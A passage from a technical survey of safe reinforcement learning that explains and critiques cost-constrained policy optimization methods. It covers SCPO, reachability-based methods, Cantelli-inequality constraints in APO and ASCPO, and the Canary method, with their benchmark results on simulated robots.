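The *increment critic* predicts how much further the maximum will rise, as shown in the last column of the table above. Its training targets for that crossing are 8, 8, 5, 5 and 0. The targets drop after each new maximum and stay at zero after the last one. If the peak comes at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode, about 900 targets are zero, and in an episode without any cost, all of them are. A network can fit such data well on average by predicting zero everywhere.

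Zhao and colleagues deal with this by discarding zero targets until they no longer outnumber the nonzero ones. They compared SCPO with and without this subsampling on a drone that has to avoid eight spherical hazards. With subsampling, the drone earned more reward and its costs fell close to zero. They also tried repeating the nonzero targets, but the results were not promising. Critics that estimate ordinary cost returns rarely have this problem, because their targets reach zero only after the last cost of the episode.

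A badly fitted critic is easy to miss in training because its average error can be low. SCPO estimates the cost advantage as $D_t + V_D(\hat s_{t+1}) - V_D(\hat s_t)$, which reduces to $D_t$ if $V_D$ is close to zero everywhere. Only the action at the step that sets a new highest cost is then penalized, and the robot learns nothing about the ten steps in which it accelerated toward the zone. The typical sign would be a small critic loss together with a highest cost that levels off well above the limit. The critic can also be checked directly, because its first-step prediction, averaged over episodes, should equal the average highest cost. If the average highest cost is 0.05 and the average first-step prediction is near 0, the critic has collapsed.

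Subsampling can cause the opposite error, in which the critic overestimates further rises. Suppose 5% of the visits to similar states lead to a further rise of 1, and the others lead to none. The correct prediction is 0.05, but a critic trained on equal numbers of zeros and ones will predict 0.5. This probably makes the policy more cautious, but it also means that the critic's output is not a calibrated forecast.

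The line search tries up to 100 step lengths, each 0.8 times the previous one. It accepts a step if the average KL divergence is at most 0.02, the reward surrogate has not fallen, and the cost surrogate has risen by no more than the margin left under the limit. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, SCPO takes CPO's recovery step, and the search drops the reward condition.

When the robot is already over the limit, the cost has no room to rise, and the search only requires that the cost surrogate not increase. Zhao and colleagues set the limit to 0 in all their experiments. Since neither the highest cost nor the margin can be negative, there was never any room, and the search always used this weaker rule. A step that passes this rule may violate the constraint that Proposition 1 assumes. The experiments therefore test a method that lowers the highest cost wherever it can, and they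 provide no evidence on how well SCPO holds the cost at a positive limit.

### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues extended Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots navigate to a goal among obstacles. They built 14 test suites from five robots: a point mass, a three-link swimmer, a drone, a four-legged ant and a two-legged walker. The hazards are circles on the ground or, for the drone, spheres in the air, and the cost is how deep the robot is inside one. In three suites the obstacles are pillars, and touching one incurs a cost of 1.

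They compared SCPO with eight baselines. TRPO without any constraint, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared above. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) takes a reward step and then projects the policy back onto the set of policies that meet the limit. TRPO-IPO subtracts a logarithmic barrier from the objective, which grows steeply as the cost nears the limit, and TRPO-FAC learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. TRPO-SL (the "safety layer") and TRPO-USL use a learned model of cost to correct individual actions. TRPO-SL corrects each action in one step using a linear approximation, and TRPO-USL makes repeated small corrections.

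The appendix lists final results averaged over two random seeds. SCPO had the lowest total cost per episode in 12 of the 14 suites. The safety layer did better in the other two, both of which used the drone. The table below gives the average total cost per episode for seven suites, with the average reward in brackets.

| Suite | SCPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-SL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.143 (2.58) | 0.294 (2.64) | 0.512 (2.59) | 0.868 (2.57) |
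| Point, 8 pillars | 0.259 (2.42) | 0.566 (2.64) | 0.663 (2.62) | 1.526 (2.56) |
| Swimmer, 8 hazards | 0.153 (2.56) | 0.420 (2.63) | 0.421 (2.60) | 9.605 (2.49) |
| Drone, 1 hazard | 0.042 (2.39) | 0.071 (2.45) | 0.077 (2.41) | 0.004 (2.43) |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.048 (2.38) | 0.694 (2.42) | 0.196 (2.42) | 0.164 (2.43) |
| Ant, 8 hazards | 0.033 (2.59) | 0.133 (2.61) | 0.167 (2.63) | 4.127 (2.55) |
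| Walker, 8 hazards | 0.055 (2.58) | 0.178 (2.62) | 0.219 (2.62) | 0.986 (2.65) |

Across the 14 suites, SCPO's episode cost was typically about a third of CPO's, usually with little loss of reward. SCPO earned the least reward of the nine methods in three suites, but the difference was substantial only with eight pillars. CPO and SCPO took nearly the same time to train.

These are good results, but they do not show that limiting the highest cost controls peaks better than limiting the total. At a limit of 0, the two constraints are the same, because both require zero cost at every step. All the constrained methods were therefore searching for the same policies, and SCPO got closer to them, so its advantage must come from how it learns. CPO discounted costs at 0.99 and so gave little weight to a collision 300 steps ahead, while SCPO did not discount costs. SCPO also adds a margin, a record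 of past costs and a different critic. Zhao and colleagues separately tested only one part of these additions, the critic's subsampling.

The measures are also indirect, because Zhao and colleagues don't compare methods on the highest cost in an episode, the quantity SCPO restricts. They plot it only for SCPO, on the ant and the walker, where it falls to around zero. Besides episode cost, the appendix reports the *cost rate*, the average cost per step over all of training, and SCPO had the lowest rate in all 14 suites.

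In an additional test with a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost rate but a higher total cost per episode than several baselines. Zhao and colleagues explain that the robot took more cautious paths around the hazards, so its episodes lasted longer. Each harmless step lowers the average cost per step but leaves the total unchanged. If a robot halves its cost per step but takes three times as many steps, its total cost rises by half. For a user with a budget per episode, SCPO was therefore a worse choice than those baselines on this task.

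Some of the baselines were weaker than they appear. In 8 of the 14 suites, TRPO-IPO's three figures match those of unconstrained TRPO to four decimal places, probably because the cost limit was 0. A logarithmic barrier requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a negative cost. TRPO-Lagrangian's settings may also have weakened its results. When Zhao and colleagues scaled up its penalty on the task with the point robot and eight hazards, its cost fell considerably, but it learned to earn reward much more slowly. They report that SCPO learned fastest on this task and was "not inferior" in cost rate, which is a smaller advantage than the main results suggest. The narrower differences could be due to chance, since there were only two seeds and the tables include no measure of spread.

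Zhao and colleagues also checked how tight their cost bound is by plotting the surrogate with its margin against the true expected highest cost on the same task. The true value slightly exceeded the surrogate at first, which they attributed to approximation errors. After that, the surrogate stayed above it by about 0.001, on values between 0.01 and 0.05. This gap is surprisingly small, because with $\delta = 0.02$ and 1,000 steps, the margin in the paper is 200 times $A_{\max}^{D}$. A gap of 0.001 would therefore require an $A_{\max}^{D}$ of around 0.000005. The code more likely used a smaller margin, in which case the plot shows that the surrogate predicts the true cost well, but not that the theorem's bound is tight.

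SCPO's final policies still incurred some cost in every suite. For safety-critical uses, Zhao and colleagues strongly recommend an explicit safety monitor alongside the policy. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) builds a monitor of this kind into training, as a filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. SCPO's constraint still applies to the violations that the original actions would have caused, so the policy learns to do without the filter.

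### Learning the maximum directly

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, offers another way to handle a maximum. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to predict the worst future value of a function $h$ that is positive during a violation and negative otherwise. For the factory robot, $h$ could be the depth inside a hazard zone, counted as negative outside it. If $s'$ is the next state, the critic's value satisfies

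$$V_h(s) = \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}.$$

With the cost as $h$, the reachability values for the five-step crossing are 8, 8, 8, 8 and 5, while SCPO's increment critic gives 8, 8, 5, 5 and 0. The two agree at the first step. After that, the reachability value still measures the danger ahead, regardless of past costs, so it does not produce the long runs of zeros that SCPO has to discard. It also gives a signal before a violation occurs, because a negative $h$ indicates how far away the violation is.

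The recursion is exact only if the environment is deterministic, which Yu and colleagues assume. Suppose the robot's cost is 4 now, and the highest cost from the next state on will be 0 or 8 with equal probability. The highest cost over the episode is then either 4 or 8, with an average of 6. But the recursion returns 4, because it takes the larger of the current cost, 4, and the next state's value, which is the average of 0 and 8. SCPO correctly returns 6 because it keeps the highest cost so far, 4, in the state and adds the expected further increase, 2.

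SCPO averages over starting states, so a safe start can offset a dangerous one. Reachability methods instead apply the limit to individual states. Yu and colleagues require $V_h(s) \le 0$ in every starting state from which some policy can avoid all violations, and they learn a separate multiplier for each state to enforce this. These states make up the largest *feasible set*. A car speeding toward a nearby obstacle is outside this set before it hits anything if it can no longer brake in time. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers hope that knowing the largest feasible set will avoid the excessive caution of other control methods.

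Outside the feasible set, Yu and colleagues minimize the worst violation. Like SCPO, this does not account for how often violations occur, because a maximum depends only on the largest one. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead minimizes the discounted total cost there, which reflects both the size and frequency of violations.

Yu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy that meets the constraint, assuming a finite number of states and suitable learning rates. They give no bound for individual updates, and they acknowledge that the method causes more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, which extends SCPO to limits that hold with high probability, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider the ability to bound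 each update the main advantage of increments. Summing increments lets them use existing tools to bound an update's error, and they know of no such bounds for reachability methods. That advantage is smaller than it appears because of the gap in the proof of SCPO's constraint proposition.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated quadrotor learned to follow a circle as closely as its altitude limits allowed and had no violations at the end of training. On three Safety Gym tasks, their method had a lower violation rate than PPO-Lagrangian. SCPO's eight baselines do not include a reachability method, so neither paper's results show which approach works better.

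## Limiting how often episodes exceed the limit

SCPO and CPO limit averages, so they permit rare episodes that go far over the limit. A limit on VaR instead allows at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes to have a cost return above $d$.

CPO can impose this requirement directly with a different cost. The environment keeps a running total of the original cost and returns a new cost of 1 at the step where the total passes $d$, and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the average total of this *indicator cost* per episode is the probability that an episode exceeds $d$, and CPO can limit it to $\alpha$. The constraint is exact, but most episodes contribute nothing to it. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and 100 crossings per update, a robot that exceeds $d$ with probability exactly $\alpha$ does so on about two crossings per batch, and on none in 13% of batches. The indicator cost is also 0 both for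 a crossing that just stays under $d$ and for one that incurs no cost.

The methods below use the mean and the variance instead, because every episode with a cost helps to estimate them.

### Cantelli's inequality

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the cost return $C$. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that $C$ exceeds its mean by $\lambda > 0$ or more:

$$P(C - \mu \ge \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

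The bound above follows from Markov's inequality. For any $u \ge 0$, an episode with $C - \mu \ge \lambda$ also has $(C - \mu + u)^2 \ge (\lambda + u)^2$. The left side is never negative and its mean is $\sigma^2 + u^2$, so it reaches $(\lambda + u)^2$ with probability at most $(\sigma^2 + u^2)/(\lambda + u)^2$. This fraction is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/\lambda$, where it equals the bound.

If the mean is below the limit, we can set $\lambda = d - \mu$. The probability of exceeding $d$ is then at most $\alpha$ whenever $\sigma^2 \le \alpha\,(\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2)$, which rearranges to

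$$\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (d - \mu)^2, \qquad \mu \le d.$$

Taking square roots gives $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1/\alpha - 1} \le d$, which is $\mu + 3\sigma \le d$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu + 7\sigma \le d$ at $\alpha = 0.02$. The condition $\mu \le d$ is also needed because squaring loses the sign of $d - \mu$. Without it, a robot that incurs a cost of exactly 100 on every crossing would satisfy the squared condition for any $d$, because its cost has no variance.

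The inequality holds for every distribution with a finite mean and variance, and no tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. Policy A from the earlier example shows why. Its cost is 10 on 90% of crossings and 100 on the rest, so its mean is 19 and its standard deviation is 27. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the condition requires $d \ge 19 + 3 \times 27 = 100$, which is the cost of the crossings on which the robot gets stuck. Policy B always has a cost of 22, so its variance is zero and it meets the condition at $d = 25$.

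For most other distributions, the condition is much stricter than necessary. If cost returns followed a normal distribution, a margin of 2.05 standard deviations would keep 98% of episodes under the limit, while Cantelli's inequality requires a margin of 7.

The variance also counts deviations below the mean. Suppose a robot has a cost of 10 on half its crossings and 0 on the others. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 5, so $\mu + 7\sigma = 40$ and it fails the condition at $d = 25$, although no crossing costs more than 10. If the robot spent five unnecessary steps in a hazard zone on each of the zero-cost crossings, the costs would be 5 and 10, $\mu + 7\sigma$ would be 25, and it would pass. A method that enforces this condition can therefore push a policy to incur more cost on its lowest-cost episodes.

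### Raising the lower end of reward

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, applied the same inequality to reward. Their method, APO, replaces TRPO's objective with

$$J_R(\pi) - k\,\mathcal{V}_R(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_R$ is the variance of the reward return over episodes and $k \ge 0$ is a constant. With $k = 0$ the objective is TRPO's. APO sets no cost limit, and Zhao and colleagues say that they leave safety constraints out of consideration. A robot trained with APO may drive through a hazard zone on every crossing if its reward is high and steady. APO matters here because a later method turns the same construction into a constraint.

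Cantelli's inequality works for the lower tail too. With $\lambda = k\mathcal{V}_R$ it gives

$$P\big(R < J_R - k\mathcal{V}_R\big) \le \frac{\mathcal{V}_R}{\mathcal{V}_R + k^2\mathcal{V}_R^2} = \frac{1}{k^2\mathcal{V}_R + 1},$$

where $R$ is the reward return of one episode. Raising $J_R - k\mathcal{V}_R$ therefore raises a level that most episodes reach.

To raise it in small steps, the algorithm has to predict how a change of policy affects the variance. APO splits the variance into two parts:

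$$\mathcal{V}_R(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s_0)\big]}_{\text{within start states}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{s_0}\big(V^{\pi}(s_0)\big)}_{\text{between start states}}.$$

Suppose the robot starts half its crossings near the charging station and half far away. The reward is the distance gained, and it averages 10 from the near start and 20 from the far one, with a variance of 4 in each case. The total variance is 29, of which 25 is the variance between start states and only the remaining 4, the variance within them, comes from luck during a crossing.

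The two parts need different bounds. The first part, the variance within a start state, follows a recursion much like the value function's. The variance from a state is the variance due to the next action and transition, plus $\gamma^2$ times the average variance from the next state. Zhao and colleagues use this recursion to limit how much the first part can change from one policy to the next. The second part depends only on the values of the start states, so it is enough to bound the change in those values.

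APO combines these results into a single function of the new policy: a lower bound on its average reward, minus $k$ times upper bounds on both parts of its variance. This function never exceeds the true $J_R - k\mathcal{V}_R$, and it equals the true quantity at the current policy. Maximizing it therefore gives a new policy $\pi'$ with

$$J_R(\pi') - k\,\mathcal{V}_R(\pi') \;\ge\; J_R(\pi) - k\,\mathcal{V}_R(\pi).$$

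APO's monotonic-improvement theorem covers only the combination of average reward and variance, so average reward may fall if the variance falls enough to make up for it. As with TRPO, the theoretical update takes very small steps, and the implementation uses a trust region instead.

Zhao and colleagues tested APO on 62 Atari games and 12 simulated robot tasks from the GUARD benchmark. They compared it with TRPO, PPO and A2C, an older method that also learns from its own policy's data. The table shows how many tasks each method scored best on at the end of training, excluding ties.

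| Measure | APO | PPO | TRPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, 62 Atari games | 29 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Worst reward, 62 Atari games | 27 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Average reward, 12 robot tasks | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst reward, 12 robot tasks | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

APO did well, and on one ant task it took less than 5% more time than TRPO. If the variance term specifically protected the worst episodes, APO's lead should be larger for worst reward than for average reward. On Atari, however, APO led PPO by 7 games on worst reward and by 12 on average reward. Measured over all of training, APO had the best worst-case reward in 26 games and PPO in 24. These results fit a method that generally optimizes better on these tasks, and they are weak evidence that APO specifically controls bad episodes. Counts of wins also don't show how large the differences were.

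Zhao and colleagues describe the value of $k$ in their experiments as large, but they recommend a moderate one after varying it on a single game, Riverraid. In that game, the method failed to control the lower bound when $k$ was very small and learned too conservatively when $k$ was very large.

### Applying the bound to the highest cost

Absolute state-wise constrained policy optimization (ASCPO) moves the variance from the objective to the constraint. Like SCPO, it limits the highest cost of an episode. With $E_D$ and $\mathcal{V}_D$ for the mean and variance of that cost, it requires

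$$E_D(\pi) + k\,\mathcal{V}_D(\pi) \le w.$$

Cantelli's inequality with $\lambda = k\mathcal{V}_D$ again gives a failure probability of at most $1/(k^2\mathcal{V}_D + 1)$. This depends on the policy, and it is largest when the variance is smallest. To get one figure that holds for every policy, Zhao and colleagues insert $\psi$, the smallest variance of any policy, which they assume to be positive. The highest cost then stays at or below $w$ with a probability of at least

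$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2\psi + 1}.$$

The guarantee weakens as $\psi$ nears zero. With $\psi = 0.01$, setting $k = 10$ gives $k^2\psi = 1$ and a confidence of only 50%. A confidence of 98% requires $k^2\psi = 49$, so $k = 70$. With $\psi = 0.0001$, the same confidence requires $k = 700$.

The difficulty comes from multiplying $k$ by the variance rather than the standard deviation. For a policy with a variance of 0.01, $k = 10$ gives a margin of $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$, which is one standard deviation. $k = 70$ gives 7 standard deviations, the margin needed for 98%. But for a policy with a variance of 1, $k = 70$ gives a margin of 70 standard deviations. A single $k$ is therefore too lax for steady policies or far too strict for variable ones. The right $k$ also depends on the unit of cost. If the cost is a depth and the user switches from metres to centimetres, $k$ has to shrink by a factor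 of 100.

Nobody can compute $\psi$ for a neural network policy, since it is a minimum over all policies. If the robot can stand still outside the hazard zones, $\psi$ is probably close to zero, which makes the stated confidence close to zero too. The inequality also holds with a trained policy's own variance, so substituting the measured value gives a more useful figure.

When the cost is either 0 or 1, as with collisions, the variance of an episode's highest cost adds no information beyond the mean. If a share $q$ of episodes contain a collision, the mean is $q$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. SCPO already limits $q$ directly, so lowering $w$ would have the same effect as ASCPO's extra term. ASCPO can therefore help only when nonzero costs differ in size.

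Theorem 1 of the ASCPO paper states that every policy from the exact update keeps its highest cost at or below $w$ with probability at least $p$. The proof inherits the gap in SCPO's bound on the mean and has other problems. Zhao and colleagues derive the variance bounds with a discount and then let $\gamma$ approach 1. One of the error terms contains the factor $(\gamma - \gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)^2$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the paper gives a limit proportional to $H(1-H)$. This is negative for any episode longer than one step, so a term that should widen the bound narrows it. The mistake looks like an extra application of L'Hôpital's rule. The argument in the TRPO paper, applied to a fixed number of steps, gives a term of the same size with the opposite sign. With 1,000 steps, that term is 999,000 times the largest advantage times the largest KL divergence, and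 the variance bound then squares it, so a corrected theorem would rule out almost any useful step.

The variance bound is also loose when the policy does not change. It adds twice the sum of the largest one-step variances, which makes it at least three times the true variance within start states. A policy that meets the real limit can therefore fail the limit used in the update. This undermines Theorem 2, which states that reward never falls, because the theorem's proof relies on the algorithm being able to keep its current policy.

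The implementation follows neither theorem closely. ASCPO and APO both replace the quantities that are hard to estimate:

| Quantity in the theory | Replacement in the code |
|---|---|
| Penalty on KL divergence in the objective | Trust region on the average KL divergence |
| Norm of the start-state distribution, equal to 1 | Tuned positive constant |
| Largest change in any single advantage after the update | Tuned constant |
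| Largest change in the value of any state | Average over states |
| Other maxima over states in the variance bounds | Averages over states |

Zhao and colleagues made these changes because the maxima were unstable to estimate. In APO's tests on Riverraid and on a task in which a four-legged robot pushes a ball, the tuned constant for the change in advantages led to higher final reward than the computed value. These changes are sensible, but they remove the link between $k$ and a probability. The constants and $k$ together determine how strongly variance counts, so a user can't set $k = 70$ and expect 98% of episodes to stay within the limit.

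Zhao and colleagues report that ASCPO handled state-wise constraints significantly better than existing methods on simulated robot locomotion, while achieving high reward. Outperforming other methods does not verify the probability claim, which requires comparing the share of episodes above $w$ with the $1 - p$ guaranteed by the formula.

### Canary: the squared cost as a sum over steps

Canary, from a September 2026 preprint by Tangri and Calliess, goes back to the cost return and uses Cantelli's condition in its original form. The user sets $d$ and $\alpha$, and the method needs neither $k$ nor $\psi$.

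The mean cost return adds up over steps, as CPO's analysis requires, but the variance $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}[C^2] - \mu^2$ also involves the square of the total. Canary therefore keeps the running total $y_t$ of earlier costs in the state and charges the amount by which each step raises the squared total. Without discounting, that is

$$\tilde c_t = (y_t + c_t)^2 - y_t^2 = c_t^2 + 2y_t c_t.$$

For the five-step crossing from the previous section:

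| Step | Cost $c_t$ | Running total $y_t$ | Charge $\tilde c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 145 |

The charges add up to 289, the square of the total cost of 17. The cost of 5 at the last step adds 145, but it would add only 25 if the crossing had incurred no cost before then. Earlier costs can have the opposite effect in SCPO, where a cost below the previous peak adds no charge. With discounting, the charge becomes $\gamma^t c_t^2 + 2y_t c_t$, where $y_t$ is the discounted running total, and the state must also include $\gamma^t$.

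Written with the two moments, Cantelli's condition is

$$B(\pi) = \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C^2] + 2d\,\mu(\pi) - \frac{\mu(\pi)^2}{\alpha} - d^2 \le 0.$$

Both moments now have surrogates of the usual kind, each with its own critic. The term $\mu^2$ is harder because it is the square of an average, not the average of anything that happens in one episode. Tangri and Calliess insert the surrogate for the mean and square it. With $L_2$ and $L_{\mu}$ for the surrogates of the second moment and the mean, the update is

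$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\;& L_R(\pi) \\
\text{subject to}\;& L_B(\pi) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)L_2(\pi) + 2d\,L_{\mu}(\pi) - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}L_{\mu}(\pi)^2 - d^2 \le 0, \\
& L_{\mu}(\pi) \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta,
\end{aligned}$$

where $L_R$ is the reward surrogate. The implementation approximates and solves this problem in the same way as CPO, with up to 10 reductions in the line search.

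### What Theorem 4.1 promises

Like CPO's bound on cost, Theorem 4.1 limits how far one update can overshoot. Let $A$ be the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy for the ordinary cost and $\tilde A$ the same for the charges $\tilde c_t$. If the new policy solves the update, then

$$B(\pi_{k+1}) \le K\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\tilde A + 2|d|A + \frac{2A}{\alpha}\Big(|\mu(\pi_k)| + \frac{A}{1-\gamma}\Big)\Big], \qquad K = \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

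and $\mu(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + KA$. The first two terms in the brackets come from the surrogates for the two moments. The last one comes from the squared mean, whose error is the error in the mean times the sum of the true and the predicted mean.

This theorem extends CPO's analysis to a limit on the tail, but the constants are large. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a cost discount of 0.99, $K$ is about 1,400, and at $\alpha = 0.02$ the last term contributes another factor of 100. Also, the theorem bounds $B$, which is in units of squared cost, rather than the share of episodes above $d$.

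The theorem gives no bound in the experiments, because Tangri and Calliess used undiscounted costs ($\gamma = 1$), which make $K$ infinite. Like CPO's bounds, the theorem also doesn't account for estimation errors.

### Recovery in three tiers

The trust region may contain no policy that satisfies both constraints. Canary therefore checks what is within reach and chooses one of three updates:

1. If no policy in the trust region has a predicted mean of $d$ or less, the update lowers the mean as far as possible.
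2. If the mean is within reach but Cantelli's condition is not, the update minimizes $L_B$ while keeping the predicted mean at or below $d$.
3. If both are within reach, the update maximizes reward under both constraints.

The method lowers the mean $\mu$ first because Cantelli's condition does not apply while $\mu$ is above $d$. Like CPO's recovery step, the first two updates do not use reward.

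Tangri and Calliess point out that none of the three guarantees that at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceed the limit. Theorem 4.1 covers only the third. For the second and third, they add a weaker result that uses Cantelli's inequality in reverse. At $\alpha = 0.02$, a policy certainly breaks the limit on frequency if its mean exceeds $d + \sigma/7$. If the new policy's standard deviation is large enough compared with the possible overshoot of the mean, its mean cannot exceed that threshold, but the policy may still break the limit on frequency.

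### Why the estimate stays stable when costs are dense

Tangri and Calliess argue that Cantelli's condition has an advantage besides caution, which is that an algorithm can estimate it from fewer episodes. They measure this by the *relative variance*, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For a batch of $N$ episodes they derive these rates:

| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance proportional to |
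|---|---|---|
| Indicator cost | Those above $d$, a share $p$ | $1/(pN)$ |
| CVaR | Those above VaR, a share $\alpha$ | $1/(\alpha N)$ |
| Cantelli | Those with any cost, a share $f$ | $1/(fN)$ |

With 1,000 episodes and $\alpha = 0.02$, about 20 episodes contribute to an estimate of CVaR. If the cost is energy use, which every episode incurs, all 1,000 contribute to the mean and the variance. As $\alpha$ falls toward zero, the first two rates grow without bound and the third does not change. Measurements on a small grid task over 30 seeds followed this pattern.

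The advantage disappears when costs are sparse. If only 1% of episodes have any cost and $\alpha = 0.02$, VaR is zero, and CVaR and Cantelli's condition both depend on the same 1% of episodes. This happens, for example, when a robot rarely enters a hazard zone. Canary's stability therefore helps least with the rare accidents that a limit on frequency is often meant to control.

Dense costs are not always enough either, because the derivation assumes that rare episodes do not contribute too much to the moments. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 10 on 99% of crossings, but gets stuck on the other 1% and incurs 100. Every crossing has a cost, so $f = 1$. The true value of $\mu + 7\sigma$ is about 74. But 37% of batches of 100 crossings contain no stuck robot, and these give an estimated variance of 0 and an estimate of 10 for $\mu + 7\sigma$. The rate $1/(fN)$ still holds for this policy, but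 with a constant of about 25. All of these methods underestimate the risk when a batch contains none of the bad episodes.

Canary's estimate also has a small bias in the unsafe direction, because it squares an estimated mean. The bias in $B$ is $-\sigma^2/(\alpha N)$. At $\alpha = 0.02$ with 100 episodes, its size is $0.5\sigma^2$, compared with the $49\sigma^2$ in the condition, so it rarely matters.

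### What the experiments found

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other methods on three tasks, all at $\alpha = 0.02$ and with 30 seeds. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward and incurs a cost for the energy of its movements. In PointGoal, a robot navigates to a target among hazards. In IcyLake, a robot crosses a 4 × 4 grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile.

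The other methods were PPO without a constraint; CPO with the indicator cost; CPPO, which limits CVaR with a Lagrangian method; and CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR within a trust region. In the table, the violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds $d$, averaged over the second half of training. The fluctuation is its standard deviation over the same period. A seed counts as safe if its average violation rate is at most 0.02. The ± figures are standard errors over seeds.

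| Task | Method | Violation rate | Fluctuation (thousandths) | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, $d = 150$ | Canary | 0.002 ± 0.000 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 100% | 81 ± 3 |
| | PPO | 0.694 ± 0.003 | 36.6 ± 2.1 | 0% | 1321 ± 7 |
| | CPO | 0.030 ± 0.000 | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 0% | 203 ± 6 |
| | CPPO | 0.048 ± 0.003 | 20.9 ± 2.2 | 3% | 48 ± 5 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 ± 0.002 | 16.8 ± 3.6 | 0% | 123 ± 5 |
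| PointGoal, $d = 100$ | Canary | 0.011 ± 0.001 | 6.1 ± 1.4 | 87% | 4.0 ± 0.6 |
| | PPO | 0.512 ± 0.006 | 23.1 ± 4.2 | 0% | 69.0 ± 0.0 |
| | CPO | 0.060 ± 0.002 | 31.0 ± 2.6 | 0% | 12.1 ± 1.2 |
| | CPPO | 0.045 ± 0.010 | 22.2 ± 4.0 | 47% | 7.3 ± 1.6 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 ± 0.001 | 11.8 ± 1.5 | 87% | 6.4 ± 2.0 |
| IcyLake, $d = 5.5$ | Canary | 0.016 ± 0.007 | 7.1 ± 2.7 | 87% | 0.67 ± 0.06 |
| | PPO | 0.308 ± 0.002 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0% | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
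| | CPO | 0.041 ± 0.003 | 9.9 ± 0.9 | 7% | 0.96 ± 0.00 |
| | CPPO | 0.354 ± 0.002 | 27.1 ± 1.5 | 0% | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 ± 0.002 | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 53% | 0.93 ± 0.01 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate and the smallest fluctuation on all three tasks. It was clearly the safest method on EcoAnt, where the cost is dense and conditions best suit its theory. On PointGoal it tied with CVaR-CPO in the share of safe seeds and earned less reward, though that difference is within the margin of error.

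On EcoAnt, Canary earned much less reward than CPO (81 against 203) and used only a tenth of the violations that the user had allowed. CPO broke the limit on every seed, but only slightly, with 3% of its episodes going over instead of 2%. All methods in the table had the same $\alpha$, so the table does not show how much reward CPO would earn with a lower threshold to offset this overshoot. That would be the more informative comparison for someone choosing between the two.

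Canary's average violation rate on IcyLake also hides some bad failures. A standard error of 0.007 over 30 seeds implies a standard deviation of about 0.038, more than twice the mean. Since 26 seeds had violation rates of 0.02 or less, at least one of the other four must have had a rate of around 0.1 or more. CVaR-CPO had more unsafe seeds on this task, but its violation rate varied much less between seeds.

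Short rollouts may have hurt the other constrained methods. On EcoAnt, each rollout covered 100 steps in 20 parallel environments, or 2,000 steps, while SCPO collected 30,000 steps before each update. Small batches probably do the most harm to methods that learn from the worst 2% of episodes.

Tangri and Calliess also examined why Canary is cautious. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended with $B > 0$, so the final policies did not satisfy Cantelli's condition. The typical distance between the mean and the limit was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required 7. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were within the user's 2% limit because the inequality is loose for these distributions. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds satisfied the condition, most by a comfortable margin.

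The same distances show why assuming a normal distribution would be dangerous. At 6.1 standard deviations, a normal distribution predicts a violation rate of around one in a billion, but the real rate on EcoAnt was about two million times higher. On PointGoal, the real rate was about 30,000 times higher than predicted.

In a further test on IcyLake with $d = 15$ and 500 seeds, the violation rate settled at between a quarter and a half of each threshold Tangri and Calliess set. A user could therefore train with a looser $\alpha$ than they actually require, then check the final policy by counting violations in test episodes. If none of 149 independent test episodes exceeds the limit, the user can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%.

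## Limiting the average cost of the worst episodes from a mean and a variance

CVaR is the average cost return of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes, so unlike VaR, it depends on how bad those episodes are. Because a direct estimate uses only those episodes, several methods instead compute CVaR from the mean and variance of cost returns over all episodes. Unlike Canary, which also uses the mean and variance, these methods assume that cost returns follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

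### CVaR under a normal distribution

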